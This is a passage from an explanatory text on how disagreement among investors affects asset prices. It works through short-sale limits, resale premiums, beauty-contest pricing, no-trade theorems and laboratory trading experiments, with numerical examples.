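Norman (2025), in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, leaves wealth and discounting unchanged but replaces the representative investor's single belief with a set of probabilities. The investor judges each plan by the least favourable of them. This reproduces the prices of a market in which no individual is cautious in that way. Jouini and Napp (2009), in *Cognitive biases and the representative agent*, similarly show that a group of people with varied beliefs can act together like one person who exaggerates small probabilities and plays down large ones, a well-known bias, even if none of them has it. Inferring traders' psychology from the behaviour of a representative investor is therefore risky.

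### When does more disagreement lower the price?

The price of a dollar in a boom fell from 50 cents to 45 because the investors disagreed, although the average of their probabilities stayed at 50%. This depends on their attitude to risk:

| γ | Price of a dollar in a boom when beliefs are 20% and 80% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.3 cents |
| 1 (log utility) | 50.0 cents |
| 2 | 45.0 cents |
| 4 | 42.5 cents |

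*Divergence of opinion in complete markets* (Varian, 1985) gives the general result. If two states have the same total wealth and the same average probability, but people disagree more about the probability of one of them, a claim to a dollar in that state costs less when γ is above 1 and more when γ is below 1. For other utility functions, the claim costs less if risk tolerance rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of wealth, and more if it rises by more than a dollar. Gollier credits this condition to Varian and Jonathan Ingersoll.

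Everyone expects to profit from their bets, and feeling richer makes an extra dollar next year less valuable to them. But the bets also make their future less certain, which has the opposite effect by making some of them want to save. The feeling of being richer matters more when γ is above 1, which Gollier considers realistic because the premium on shares has been so large.

Varian's result is compatible with the finding that a share's price stays the same when forecasts spread out around their weighted average, because Varian's result holds the average probabilities constant and the other finding holds the average forecast constant. Suppose there are two shares and two CARA traders, each with a risk tolerance of 80. One trader expects a share to pay 80 and the other expects 120, each with a standard deviation of 20. The price is 95, as it would be if both expected 100. Averaging the traders'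 probabilities for each possible payoff gives a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 28. If both traders believed that distribution, the price would be 90.10. The disagreement therefore has no effect on the price compared with a market where everyone holds the average forecast, but it raises the price by $4.90 compared with one where everyone holds the average probabilities.

A share pays in many states, so its price also depends on which states people disagree about. Gollier's *Who should we believe?* (2003) shows that when γ is above 1 and most of the disagreement is about the chance of a boom, the consensus gives the boom too little weight and the premium on shares goes up. If most of the disagreement is about the chance of a crash, the consensus gives the crash too little weight and the premium goes down.

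In the later version of his paper, Gollier estimates how large the effect could be. He assumes that everyone has a γ of 2. If everyone expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year, the premium on shares is 0.25% a year. If half expect growth of 9.2% and half expect a fall of 5.1%, the premium rises to 1.11%. That is more than four times as much, but far less than the 6% that US investors earned over the twentieth century, and Gollier concedes that the assumed disagreement is extreme. For small disagreements the effect is close to zero.

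## How do short-sale limits and plans to resell move the price away from beliefs?

The formula for share prices includes every trader's forecast, even those of traders who think the share is overpriced. At a price of 95, someone with Ann's risk tolerance who expected a payoff of 80 would want to hold −1.5 shares. Holding a negative number of shares requires selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and later buying them back to return to the lender. A trader who borrows a share, sells it for 95 and buys it back for 80 makes 15, less the lender's fee.

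Many traders can't or won't sell short. Some funds' rules forbid it, lenders may raise their fees or ask for the shares back at a bad moment, and the possible loss has no limit because a price can keep rising. *Short-Selling Risk* found that shares that are riskier to short go on to earn lower returns, as expected if pessimists avoid shorting them and leave their prices too high. The problem hardly arises on a prediction market, because a pessimist can buy a No contract.

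### Miller's argument

Miller argued in 1977 that when pessimists cannot sell short, the price reflects optimists' views, so it rises as opinions spread out. *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2004) expresses this argument in a version of Lintner's model.

Suppose a large number of traders all have Ann's risk tolerance of 40 and put the standard deviation at 20, and there is half a share for each of them. Their forecasts are spread evenly from 100 − k to 100 + k. If they can all sell short, the price is 95 whatever k is. If nobody can, traders whose forecasts are below the price p own nothing, and the rest must hold all the shares. The fraction of traders above the price is (100 + k − p)/2k, and their forecasts exceed it by (100 + k − p)/2 on average. Each wants 0.1 of a share per dollar of that gap, so the market clears when

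0.1 × (100 + k − p)² / 4k = 0.5, or p = 100 + k − √(20k).

| Forecasts range from | Price with short selling | Price without it | Traders who own shares without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 95 | 95.00 | 100% |
| 90 to 110 | 95 | 95.86 | 71% |
| 80 to 120 | 95 | 100.00 | 50% |
| 55 to 145 | 95 | 115.00 | 33% |

In the first row, the ban has no effect because no trader's forecast is below the price, so nobody wants to sell short. In the later rows, the price rises with disagreement, even though the average forecast stays at 100. The price equals the average forecast in the third row only because the effect of excluding pessimists happens to offset the risk premium exactly. In the last row, two-thirds of the traders think the share is overpriced but cannot sell it short.

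### Do the optimists allow for the missing pessimists?

Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia replied in 1987 that rational traders would know that some pessimists were missing, and would take this into account.

Suppose a share will pay 80 or 120 with equal probability. One trader, who owns no shares, has a 50% chance of knowing which, and trades only with that knowledge. Everyone else knows this. If the trader buys, the others raise the price to 120. If short selling is possible, the price falls to 80 when the trader sells and stays at 100 when the trader places no order.

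If short selling is impossible, the lack of an order could mean either that the trader knows nothing or that the news is bad. No order arrives three-quarters of the time, and in two-thirds of those cases the share will pay 80, so its expected payoff is 93.33. The price is therefore 120 a quarter of the time and 93.33 otherwise, which averages 100. The ban doesn't make the share overpriced on average, but it slows the response to bad news, since the price falls only to 93.33 when the trader knows the share will pay 80.

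Which side is right depends on why traders disagree. If each trader knows something the others don't, a buyer who notices that no pessimists are selling should lower their own forecast. Miller's optimists have the same facts as the pessimists, or think they do, so they see no reason to lower theirs.

### Disagreement and later returns

If disagreement makes a share too expensive, its later returns should be low. Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina tested this in 2002 with US shares from 1983 to 2000. Each month they sorted companies into five groups by how much analysts' earnings forecasts differed, and measured the next month's returns. The group with the most disagreement earned 9.48% a year less than the group with the least. The gap was widest among small companies and those whose shares had done badly over the past year.

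This is evidence against Diamond and Verrecchia, because returns would not be lower on average if traders had fully allowed for the missing pessimists. But the study sorted stocks only by disagreement, and Miller's argument also requires that the shares be hard to sell short. Scherbina had found a similar pattern among companies in the S&P 500, whose shares are easier to borrow, which suggests that the pattern may have another cause.

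As Miller's argument predicts, Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu found significant overvaluation among shares that investors disagreed about strongly and that were also hard to sell short, but no systematic overvaluation when either condition was absent (*Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation*, 2006).

*Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, however, found that shares with more disagreement earned higher returns, not lower ones. It used a measure of disagreement designed to exclude uncertainty about a company's future, which also makes analysts' forecasts differ more. The higher returns fit models in which anyone can sell short and disagreement lowers the price, which Doukas and co-authors call the divergence of opinion discount hypothesis.

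The most direct test of Miller's argument is an experiment that Steven Kaplan, Tobias Moskowitz and Berk Sensoy published in 2013. They had a fund manager lend out a randomly chosen part of its holdings of shares that were expensive to borrow. Lending fees fell, but share prices did not. However, short sellers could already borrow these shares for a fee, so the experiment measured the effect of making short selling cheaper, not of making it possible. Miller's argument looks sound for the minority of shares that pessimists cannot sell short, but doubtful as an account of share prices in general.

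Short-sale limits could affect prices more widely when traders disagree about the whole economy. If two traders' forecasts for the market differ by 10 points, their forecasts for a share that moves twice as much as the market will differ by about 20. *Speculative Betas* (Hong and Sraer, 2016) uses this to explain why such shares have often earned less than their risk would justify. Pessimists about the market cannot or will not short these shares, so the shares become overpriced when disagreement is high.

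### Paying for the chance to resell

Miller's traders buy once and wait for the payoff, but real shareholders can sell at any time, which can push the price above even the most optimistic trader's valuation of the dividends. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, call investors speculative if the right to resell a share makes them willing to pay more for it than if they had to keep it forever.

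In their example, a share pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each period. Two groups of risk-neutral traders value a dollar next period at 75 cents today. Both groups think the chance of a dividend depends only on whether the share has just paid one, but they disagree about the chances, and nothing that happens will change their minds. Each group has enough money to buy every share, and nobody can sell short.

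| Last period | A's chance of a dividend | B's chance of a dividend | Worth to A if held forever | Worth to B if held forever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dividend | 1/2 | 1/3 | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| Dividend | 1/3 | 3/4 | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

The values for holding the share forever come from a pair of equations for each group. For group A, if V₀ is the value after no dividend and V₁ the value after a dividend,

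- V₀ = 0.75 × [ ½V₀ + ½(1 + V₁) ]
- V₁ = 0.75 × [ ⅔V₀ + ⅓(1 + V₁) ]

Group B values the dividends more highly in both cases, at $1.45 after a period with no dividend and $1.91 after a period with one. Plans to resell push the price above these values. After a period with no dividend, an A trader could buy at $1.45, wait for the first dividend, and then sell to B for $1.91. A traders value that plan at $1.75, so the price after no dividend must be at least $1.75. Traders in B who own the share after a dividend can then plan to sell it to A for $1.75 when the dividends stop. That raises the share's value to B from $1.91 to $2.03, which makes A's plan more valuable.

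The process settles where the price in each case equals the most that either group would pay to hold the share for one period and then sell:

- p₀ = 0.75 × the larger of ½p₀ + ½(1 + p₁) and ⅔p₀ + ⅓(1 + p₁)
- p₁ = 0.75 × the larger of ⅔p₀ + ⅓(1 + p₁) and ¼p₀ + ¾(1 + p₁)

Harrison and Kreps prove that checking one-period plans is enough, because if none of them is worth more than the price, no plan that lasts longer is either. Owning the share is worth more if it pays a dividend, so the larger term always belongs to the group that thinks a dividend is more likely, which is A after no dividend and B after a dividend. The equations become p₀ = 0.6 × (1 + p₁) and 0.4375 × p₁ = 0.1875 × p₀ + 0.5625. Their solution is p₀ = 24/13, or $1.85, and p₁ = 27/13, or $2.08.

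After a period with no dividend, A traders therefore pay $1.85 for a share whose dividends they think are worth $1.33 and B traders think are worth $1.45. The price is what the share would be worth to someone who always used the higher of the two groups' estimates of the chance of a dividend, a half after no dividend and three-quarters after one, though no trader holds both estimates. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Bubbles* also notes that every share changes hands each time dividends start or stop.

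The result depends on both the short-sale ban and optimists having enough money to buy all the shares. If neither group could afford them all, both would have to own some, so the price would have to be low enough to attract whichever group was more pessimistic at the time. In this example, the price would be $1.00 in both cases, less than either group thinks the dividends are worth. QuantEcon suggests that allowing short sales would have the same effect. But if both groups also had unlimited money, they would make unlimited bets against each other, which is why Harrison and Kreps needed the ban. With risk-averse traders, short selling would stop once everyone had the same marginal valuation, as in Lintner's model.

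A more serious objection is that, in the model, the groups disagree about dividends forever but agree exactly on the price in every future circumstance. Harrison and Kreps call this a heroic assumption. Without it, a trader would have to guess how others will price the share, and the resale premium would depend on that guess.

### Traders who learn, and traders who are too confident

*Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (Morris, 1995) drops the assumption that traders never learn from experience. In each period, a new share pays a $1 dividend with the same unknown probability. One trader starts by treating every probability as equally likely and, after s dividends in t periods, estimates the chance of a dividend in the next period as (s + 1)/(t + 2). Another starts from a different standard rule for expressing ignorance and estimates it as (s + ½)/(t + 1).

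Before any dividends, both traders put the chance of a dividend at 50%. After one period with a dividend, their estimates are 67% and 75%, and after one without, 33% and 25%. Either way, one trader will value the share more than the other, and today's owner will be able to sell to that trader. The higher estimates, 75% and 33%, average 54%, which is above the 50% they both started with, so the chance to resell is worth something. Morris calculates an opening price 8% above what either trader thinks the dividends are worth.

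The premium disappears as evidence accumulates and the traders' estimates converge. After 60 dividends in 100 periods, the two estimates are 59.8% and 59.9%. There is no premium if one trader is more optimistic after every possible history, because that trader would keep the share.

Morris uses this to explain the high prices of newly listed companies, which Miller had also attributed to disagreement. Amy Edwards and Kathleen Weiss Hanley weakened this explanation in 2010 by finding plenty of short selling in newly listed shares. Whether people with the same evidence can reasonably keep different starting beliefs is a separate question.

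In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, Scheinkman and Xiong (2003) model lasting disagreement as a result of overconfidence. Two groups see the same two sources of news about a company, but each group trusts a different source too much. Their forecasts cross repeatedly, and the owner sells when the other group becomes more optimistic. The buyer pays for the dividends and for the chance to sell the share back later, so the value of each owner's option to resell includes the value of the next owner's option.

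Even small differences in belief can then produce a large premium, heavy trading and volatile prices. In the late 1990s, US internet companies made up 6% of the stock market's value but 20% of its trading volume, according to figures that Scheinkman and Xiong quote in their 2004 survey. In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, a tax on each trade would cut speculative trading substantially where trading is cheap but have little effect on the premium or on volatility.

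Extra shares can shrink the premium. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) studies companies whose insiders must wait before they can sell. In the earlier example with forecasts from 80 to 120, suppose half of the shares belong to insiders who cannot yet sell. If those shares come onto the market unexpectedly, the price falls from 105.86 to 100 when short selling is banned, but only from 97.50 to 95 when it is allowed. In the paper's model, investors expect the extra shares and trade on that expectation too.

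### Keynes's beauty contest

Plans to resell can move the price away from traders' beliefs about the payoff even when everyone can sell short. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers chose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to the average of everyone's. To win, a reader had to guess what others would choose, knowing that they were guessing too. Keynes wrote that investors had reached the stage of "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

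Economists call a forecast of other people's forecasts a higher-order expectation. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) models a market in which these forecasts set the price. The asset pays off once, at the end. Each trader buys it, holds it for one period and sells it to the next generation, and so cares about the next price rather than the payoff. Each trader has both private and public information about the payoff.

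Traders have CARA utility, so today's price is the average forecast of tomorrow's price minus an allowance for risk. The quantity for sale varies randomly around zero in this model, so the allowance averages out to nothing. Tomorrow's price is in turn the average forecast of the price after that. With three trading dates left and Ē standing for the average forecast on a given date, the price is on average

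p₁ = Ē₁[ Ē₂[ Ē₃[ payoff ] ] ].

A trader's forecast of their own future forecast of the payoff equals their current forecast, because nobody can predict how their own forecast will change. This doesn't hold for the average forecast of traders who know different things.

Suppose public information suggests that an asset will pay 100, but it will actually pay 120. Each trader also has a private estimate, which is 120 plus a random error and is as reliable as the public information. A sensible trader forecasts the midpoint of the two. The random errors cancel out across a large crowd, so the average forecast is 110.

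A trader whose private estimate is 130 forecasts a payoff of 115. The trader knows that the average forecast will be halfway between 100 and the true payoff, and so expects it to be 107.50. Across all traders, the average expectation of the average forecast is 105, and another round of forecasting the average gives 102.50. If public information has precision α (the inverse of its variance) and private information has precision β, the weight on the true payoff after k rounds is (β/(α + β))ᵏ, and the rest of the weight is on public information.

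| Rounds of forecasting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates as precise as public information | 110.0 | 105.0 | 102.5 | 100.6 |
| Private estimates three times as precise | 115.0 | 111.3 | 108.4 | 104.7 |

With three trading dates left, the price in the first row would be 102.50, although the average trader expects 110. Public information gets too much weight because everyone has seen it, which makes it a better guide to what other people think than to what the asset will pay. The price can be above or below the average forecast. If the payoff were going to be 80, the average forecast would be 90 and the price would be 97.50. In Harrison and Kreps's model, by contrast, the price is never below any trader's valuation of the dividends.

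This example leaves out what traders can learn from past and current prices. Allen and colleagues include this learning in their full model and find that it reduces the gap without closing it. At every date except the last, the price, averaged over the random supply, is further from the true payoff than the average forecast. It moves toward the true payoff slowly, in the same direction each time. If traders were almost risk-neutral, they would trade so heavily on their private information that prices would reveal it and the gap would vanish. If they were extremely risk-averse, prices would reveal almost nothing and the simple example would be nearly exact.

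The gap between the price and the average forecast of the payoff comes mostly from traders' short horizons. In a two-date version where traders stay until the end and supply is so random that prices reveal nothing, the average price on both dates equals the average forecast. Allen and colleagues reply that their result needs only some traders who must sell early, which is realistic, although the gap is smaller when fewer do.

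Bacchetta and van Wincoop (2008), in *Higher Order Expectations in Asset Pricing*, extend the idea to a share that pays dividends indefinitely. Today's price depends on the average forecast of next year's average forecast of the dividend due in two years, and each further year adds another round of forecasting. They call the difference between this price and one based on simple average forecasts the higher order wedge. The wedge makes the price less volatile and less closely tied to future dividends. It can be large, and is largest when private information is of moderate quality. It disappears if traders can be ranked so that each knows everything that those below them know, even though they still disagree about what the share will pay.

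## Can private information alone make rational people trade?

Ann and Bob stopped trading once both valued a little more of the share at 95. Suppose Ann then reads a private report that lowers the payoff she expects from 100 to 90 and leaves its standard deviation at 20. Her marginal valuation falls to 85. Bob has not seen the report and still values the share at 95, so both would seem to gain if she sold him a little more at 90.

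But Bob should ask why Ann is selling. Before she read the report she would have refused 90, so she must have learned something that makes the share worth less than that to her. Ann and Bob now hold shares in proportion to their risk tolerances, so if Bob knew what Ann knows, he would value the share as she does. He would therefore regret paying any price at which she gains by selling. If Bob thinks this through, he refuses, and the report leads to no trade.

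Economists have proved versions of this, called no-trade theorems, for many kinds of markets. The theorems depend on assumptions about what traders believe at the start and what they know about each other.

### Agreeing to disagree

A trader's prior is the probability they give an event before they receive any private information. Traders have a common prior if they all start from the same probabilities. Any disagreement between them must then come from differences in their private information.

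A fact is common knowledge between Ann and Bob if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two traders who shake hands on a deal have common knowledge of it, as Neeman (1996) points out in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*. If they instead send orders to a market maker, neither knows whether the other will trade, so the trade is not common knowledge.

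In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that their probabilities for an event differ, however different their information is. Suppose it were common knowledge that Ann gives rain a 60% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Any private information Ann could have, consistent with what is common knowledge, must lead her to 60%, or her 60% would not be common knowledge. The chance of rain given only what is common knowledge is therefore 60%. The same reasoning about Bob makes it 40%. The common prior allows only one value for this chance, so Ann's and Bob's probabilities must be equal.

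Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann's example of this can be put as a card game. A card is equally likely to be a 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the event is that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is a 4.

Suppose the card is a 1. Ann gives the event a chance of one-half, and Bob, who knows only that the card is not a 4, gives it one-third. Bob knows Ann's probability because she would say one-half whatever she had learned, and Ann knows Bob's because she can tell that the card is not a 4. But their disagreement is not common knowledge, because Bob thinks the card may be a 3, in which case Ann would not know whether his probability was one-third or one.

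Ann and Bob's disagreement disappears if they keep talking. Bob announces one-third, so everyone knows the card is not a 4. If it were a 3, Ann would now know that and say zero. When she says one-half again, Bob learns that the card is not a 3 and moves to one-half himself. Aumann's result implies that people who keep telling each other their revised probabilities will end up with the same probability.

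Reaching agreement can take several rounds, because people cannot tell from a probability alone how much evidence it is based on. Suppose two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it without the other seeing. Someone who sees a single head will give the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and so will someone who sees three heads and a tail. If each knows that the other tossed once, and one got a head and the other a tail, both will move to one-half as soon as they compare probabilities. If neither knows how often the other tossed, each may at first give more weight to their own tosses.

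Aumann noticed that real people who respect each other's opinions often keep disagreeing, and thought this might be evidence against common priors. But he did not think it conclusive, since people may also suspect each other of systematic errors in handling evidence.

### The theorem of Milgrom and Stokey

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) moved from probabilities to trade. In their model, traders first divide up the assets, and then each receives a signal, a piece of private information about what the assets will pay. They make four assumptions:

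- The first division is Pareto-optimal, as it would be after a round of trading in which people could buy a dollar payable in any circumstance that matters to them.
- Every trader is either risk-averse or risk-neutral.
- Traders agree on what signals mean. One may think a recession has a 20% chance and another 60%, as long as both think, for example, that a fall in factory orders is three times as likely if a recession is coming.
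- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that what some traders give up equals what others receive, and that each trader likes the trade at least as much as not trading.

Under these assumptions, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, no trade happens. The result holds for exchanges, auctions and private negotiations. The economist Milton Harris called it the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would accept him as a member.

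The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a trade is commonly known to suit everyone and that at least one trader strictly gains. Before anyone received a signal, the traders could have agreed to make this trade whenever it became common knowledge that they all wanted it, and otherwise to do nothing. Each trader would want the trade after any signal they could receive in those cases, so each would also have wanted the agreement beforehand. The agreement would therefore have left someone better off and no one worse off than the original division of assets did, which is impossible because that division was Pareto-optimal.

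Halevy (1998), in *Trade Between Rational Agents as a Result of Asymmetric Information*, shows that if each circumstance always produces the same signals, this step needs only the sure-thing principle and no probabilities. The principle says that a choice between two contracts should not depend on circumstances in which they pay the same. Signing the contract and not signing it pay differently only in circumstances where the trade would take place, so anyone who follows the principle can ignore all the others.

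Noisier signals require one more step, because the contract might pay out according to the signals themselves, while the first division was optimal only among contracts on what the assets pay. This step uses the assumptions about risk and the meaning of signals. For each possible payoff, the traders could replace the contract's terms with the average of those terms over the signals. That removes a side bet on the signals, which leaves traders who dislike risk no worse off. If strictly risk-averse traders were all merely indifferent to some trade, making half of it would leave them all better off, which is again impossible.

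### A bet that unravels

Common knowledge is the most demanding of the assumptions, and Milgrom and Stokey use an example to show how much their result depends on it. Two risk-neutral people consider a $1 bet at even odds on whether an event will happen. One of five possible signals occurs, and each bettor can only narrow down which one. The table shows the chance of each combination of signal and outcome, which both bettors know.

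| Signal | Event happens | Event does not happen | What the Yes bettor learns | What the No bettor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. The Yes bettor knows only that it is 3 or 4. There is a 30% chance of a 3 or 4, and a 20% chance of a 3 or 4 with the event happening, so the Yes bettor expects to win with probability two-thirds. The No bettor knows only that the signal is 2 or 3 and, by the same arithmetic, also expects to win with probability two-thirds. If neither thinks any further, they bet.

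They also bet if each thinks one step further. The Yes bettor asks whether the No bettor's acceptance reveals anything. If the signal is 3, the No bettor sees a two-thirds chance of winning and accepts. If it is 4, the No bettor knows only that it is 4 or 5. That gives a five-ninths chance of winning, so the No bettor also accepts. Acceptance therefore seems to reveal nothing, and the Yes bettor goes ahead. The No bettor reasons in the same way.

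The bettors lose their reason to bet once each fully accounts for the other's reasoning. At signal 5, the Yes bettor knows the signal exactly, has only a 20% chance of winning and refuses. A No bettor who has narrowed the signal to 4 or 5 therefore has a partner only at 4, where the No bettor's chance of winning is 25%, and so refuses too. A Yes bettor who has narrowed it to 3 or 4 then has a partner only at 3, where the chance of winning is one-half. The same steps, starting from signal 1, bring the No bettor's chance to one-half as well.

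Two risk-neutral bettors are then indifferent, and any risk aversion or fee, however small, makes both refuse. At signal 3, each bettor knows that the other would accept based on the other's own evidence, but this is not common knowledge, because the Yes bettor thinks the signal may be 4. If it were 4, the No bettor would think it may be 5, and at 5 the Yes bettor would refuse.

Jean Tirole found a similar limit on speculation in 1982. In a market where people trade only to profit from information, risk-averse traders do not trade, and risk-neutral traders may trade but do not expect to gain from it. Gains and losses add up to zero, so if nobody expects to lose, nobody can expect to gain. Harrison and Kreps's risk-neutral traders can all expect a profit only because they have no common prior.

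### Prices can move without trade

The theorem covers only trade that starts from a Pareto-optimal division, so it does not rule out trade to share risk. It also allows prices to change. Milgrom and Stokey show that after traders receive their signals, some set of prices always reveals all the signals and leaves everyone content to keep what they have. The new price of a dollar payable in a given state is proportional to its old price times the probability of the signals in that state.

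The three log-utility traders who gave an event chances of 20%, 30% and 90% settled on a price of 46.7 cents. Suppose evidence then arrives that all three consider three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each trader's odds triple, so their beliefs rise to about 43%, 56% and 96%. The odds implied by the price also triple, which raises it to 72.4 cents. At that price none of them wants to buy or sell, so the price rises by more than half without any trade.

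If only one trader had seen the evidence, the others could work out its strength from the change in the price. They would not need to know anyone's wealth, attitude to risk or prior belief, because none of these affects how much the odds change. Milgrom and Stokey think this is more plausible than the usual models, in which traders must infer information from the level of a price that also depends on all three. They also prove that once traders have seen the change in prices, their own private signals give them no further useful information.

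This creates a puzzle that Milgrom and Stokey call disturbing. If traders cannot profit from information, why would they gather it, and if they don't trade on it, how does it get into the price? The usual answer is that informed traders profit at the expense of people who trade for other reasons.

The economist David Glasner draws a harsher conclusion in *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, a 2021 post on his blog, Uneasy Money. He argues that because people do profit from private information, Milgrom and Stokey had refuted rational expectations, the assumption that traders make full use of everything they can observe and know that others do too. On this account, rational expectations means that every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price, which removes any need to explain how markets reach it. Glasner adds that a price change can have several causes,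 so traders who don't know the cause cannot infer much from it.

In the example, the odds triple only because of the evidence. If a large trader had also lost money that day, or needed to hedge, the others could not infer the evidence from the price. The point about causes is therefore a good one, but it counts more against learning from prices than against the no-trade result itself. In the five-signal bet, the terms were fixed in advance and neither bettor had to calculate a market price. Each needed the patience to follow the other's reasoning to the end, and the confidence that the other would do the same.

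### Small doubts about the other trader

Even a small loss of that confidence can be enough to make both sides bet. Suppose that in the five-signal bet, each bettor accepts by mistake 1% of the time when they should refuse. The Yes bettor knows the signal is 3 or 4. If it is 3, the bet is fair. If it is 4, the No bettor should refuse, but a mistaken acceptance would give the Yes bettor a 75% chance of winning. Betting is now worth about a third of a cent on average, so a risk-neutral Yes bettor accepts. The No bettor has the same reason to accept, since the Yes bettor may be accepting by mistake at signal 2.

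So at signal 3 both accept, and neither is making a mistake. Each bets because there is a small chance that the other is making one. Since they are risk-neutral, they would be happy to raise the stake from $1 to $1 million.

Neeman proves in general that a slight doubt about the other's rationality is enough for risk-neutral traders to trade any amount, provided their information overlaps in a suitable way. In Neeman's example, a trader reads the news on the way to work and decides what to trade on arrival at nine o'clock. One day the trader is late, and a junior colleague buys an asset instead of selling it. Trade can occur even if nobody is late, as long as some traders suspect that others may suspect someone is.

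These doubts can be very small. Neeman replaces common knowledge with common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone does, and so on. For any p below 100%, traders' information can be such that both the trade and their rationality are common p-belief. But if rationality is certain, no trader can strictly gain from trade that starts at a Pareto-optimal division. This holds whatever the traders' attitudes to risk, even if the trade is not common knowledge.

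When traders are risk-averse, small doubts lead only to small trades. In the five-signal bet with one mistake in a hundred, a trader with Ann's risk tolerance of 40 would want to stake about 39 cents. If mistakes happened one time in ten, the stake would be about $3.34. Neeman's argument shows that the no-trade theorem is fragile, but it explains heavy trading by risk-averse people only if mistakes are frequent or the traders' tolerance for risk is large.

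### What people do in the laboratory

In real markets it is almost impossible to tell whether private information caused a trade, because nobody can observe what each trader knows and what else they own. Experimenters can control both in a laboratory. In *No Trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) recruited 86 Princeton students to play 20 rounds of a bargaining game, with a new partner and a randomly chosen role each round. The seller owned an asset that was worth the same to both players. Each player saw a private number between 0 and 100. The asset's value was the average of the two numbers in some sessions, and the smaller or the larger of them in others. Either the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused it, or both submitted prices at once.

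The two numbers together fix the value exactly, so the players have no risk to share, and their attitudes to risk cannot justify a trade. Rational players should therefore not trade. In *No trade*, the published version of their paper, Carrillo and Palfrey (2010) reported that pairs traded between 19% and 35% of the time, depending on the rules.

Sellers usually lost, and the rules of thumb that Carrillo and Palfrey fitted to the 2007 data show why. When the asset's value was the average of the two traders' numbers and the seller named the price, a seller who saw 50 typically asked for about 62. Given the seller's number, the asset was worth 50 on average, so the price seemed to leave a profit of 12. But buyers tended to accept 62 only if their own number was above about 71. Those buyers' numbers averaged about 85, which made the asset worth about 68, so the seller lost about 6 on a sale.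 Over all such sales, sellers lost 4.6 on average, although they would have gained 13.9 if buyers had accepted every offer.

Players showed little sign of learning. Under the same rules, pairs traded in 33% of the first ten rounds and 31% of the last ten, even though they saw their partner's number after each round.

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008), in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, found that people do learn. They ran seven versions of a market with 280 subjects, mostly students in London. Each subject received one of two clues about an asset's value, then set a buying price and a selling price. In some versions, the buyer and seller each earned a 5 pence bonus per trade, so both could gain from trading.

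For the first few rounds, subjects traded about as much without the bonus as with it. Over 30 rounds, trade fell substantially without the bonus but held steady with it. Subjects who had lost money became more cautious and widened the gap between their two prices. The decline was sharpest when the clues accounted for most of the asset's value and luck for little, which made it harder to blame a loss on chance. Each subject also faced four possible partners in every round, so they had 120 chances to learn, compared with 20 in Carrillo and Palfrey's game. That may partly explain why the two experiments had different results.

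### Why people trade when they should not

To find out what goes wrong, Magnani and Oprea (2026), in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, reduced the problem to a swap and ran it online with 250 people. One player holds a red security and the other a blue one. A colour is drawn at random, and the matching security pays $10 while the other pays $2. Each player gets a private clue about the drawn colour, and the clue is right 70% of the time. If both players agree to swap, they exchange securities and each pays a $2 fee.

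A player with a red security and a blue clue should expect to lose by swapping with a sensible partner, even though the clue alone makes the red security worth $4.40 on average and the blue one $7.60, or $5.60 after the $2 fee. A sensible partner with a blue security will agree only after getting a red clue. The two clues then cancel out, so both securities are worth $6 on average and each player pays $2 for nothing. Each player holds one risky security before and after the swap, so caution about risk cannot explain a decision to trade.

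Magnani and Oprea also asked people what they would do if they could see their partner's clue.

| Own clue | Partner's clue | Agreed to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Favours swapping | Hidden | 66% |
| Favours swapping | Shown, favours keeping | 32% |
| Favours keeping | Shown, favours swapping | 18% |

In the first row, a swap with a sensible partner could happen only in the situation that the second row describes. Half of those who would have traded stopped when they could see the partner's clue instead of having to work it out. Magnani and Oprea estimate that between a third and just over half of the subjects failed to consider what the partner's willingness to swap revealed. The last two rows contain the same evidence, one clue for each colour, so the gap between them suggests that some people give their own clue too much weight. About a third of subjects also agreed at least once to swap against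 their own clue, which looks like plain error.

Some partners swapped when their clue implied they shouldn't. Mistakes of this kind make trade worthwhile in Neeman's argument, but Magnani and Oprea calculated that they were too rare to make trading worth the $2 fee.

A low opinion of other players did not explain the trading either. People who expected their partner to score well on a reasoning test ignored the partner's information as often as everyone else did, and people who scored well themselves were no less likely to trade.

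Economists often blame excess trading on overconfidence, so Magnani and Oprea ran a second version in which players who solved more of six puzzles got more accurate clues. When the two clues conflicted and a player's own clue favoured swapping, the share who swapped rose from 32% to 50%. But players who thought they had done better than their partner were no more likely than the others to overweight their own clue. Magnani and Oprea conclude that people attend more to a clue they feel they have earned.

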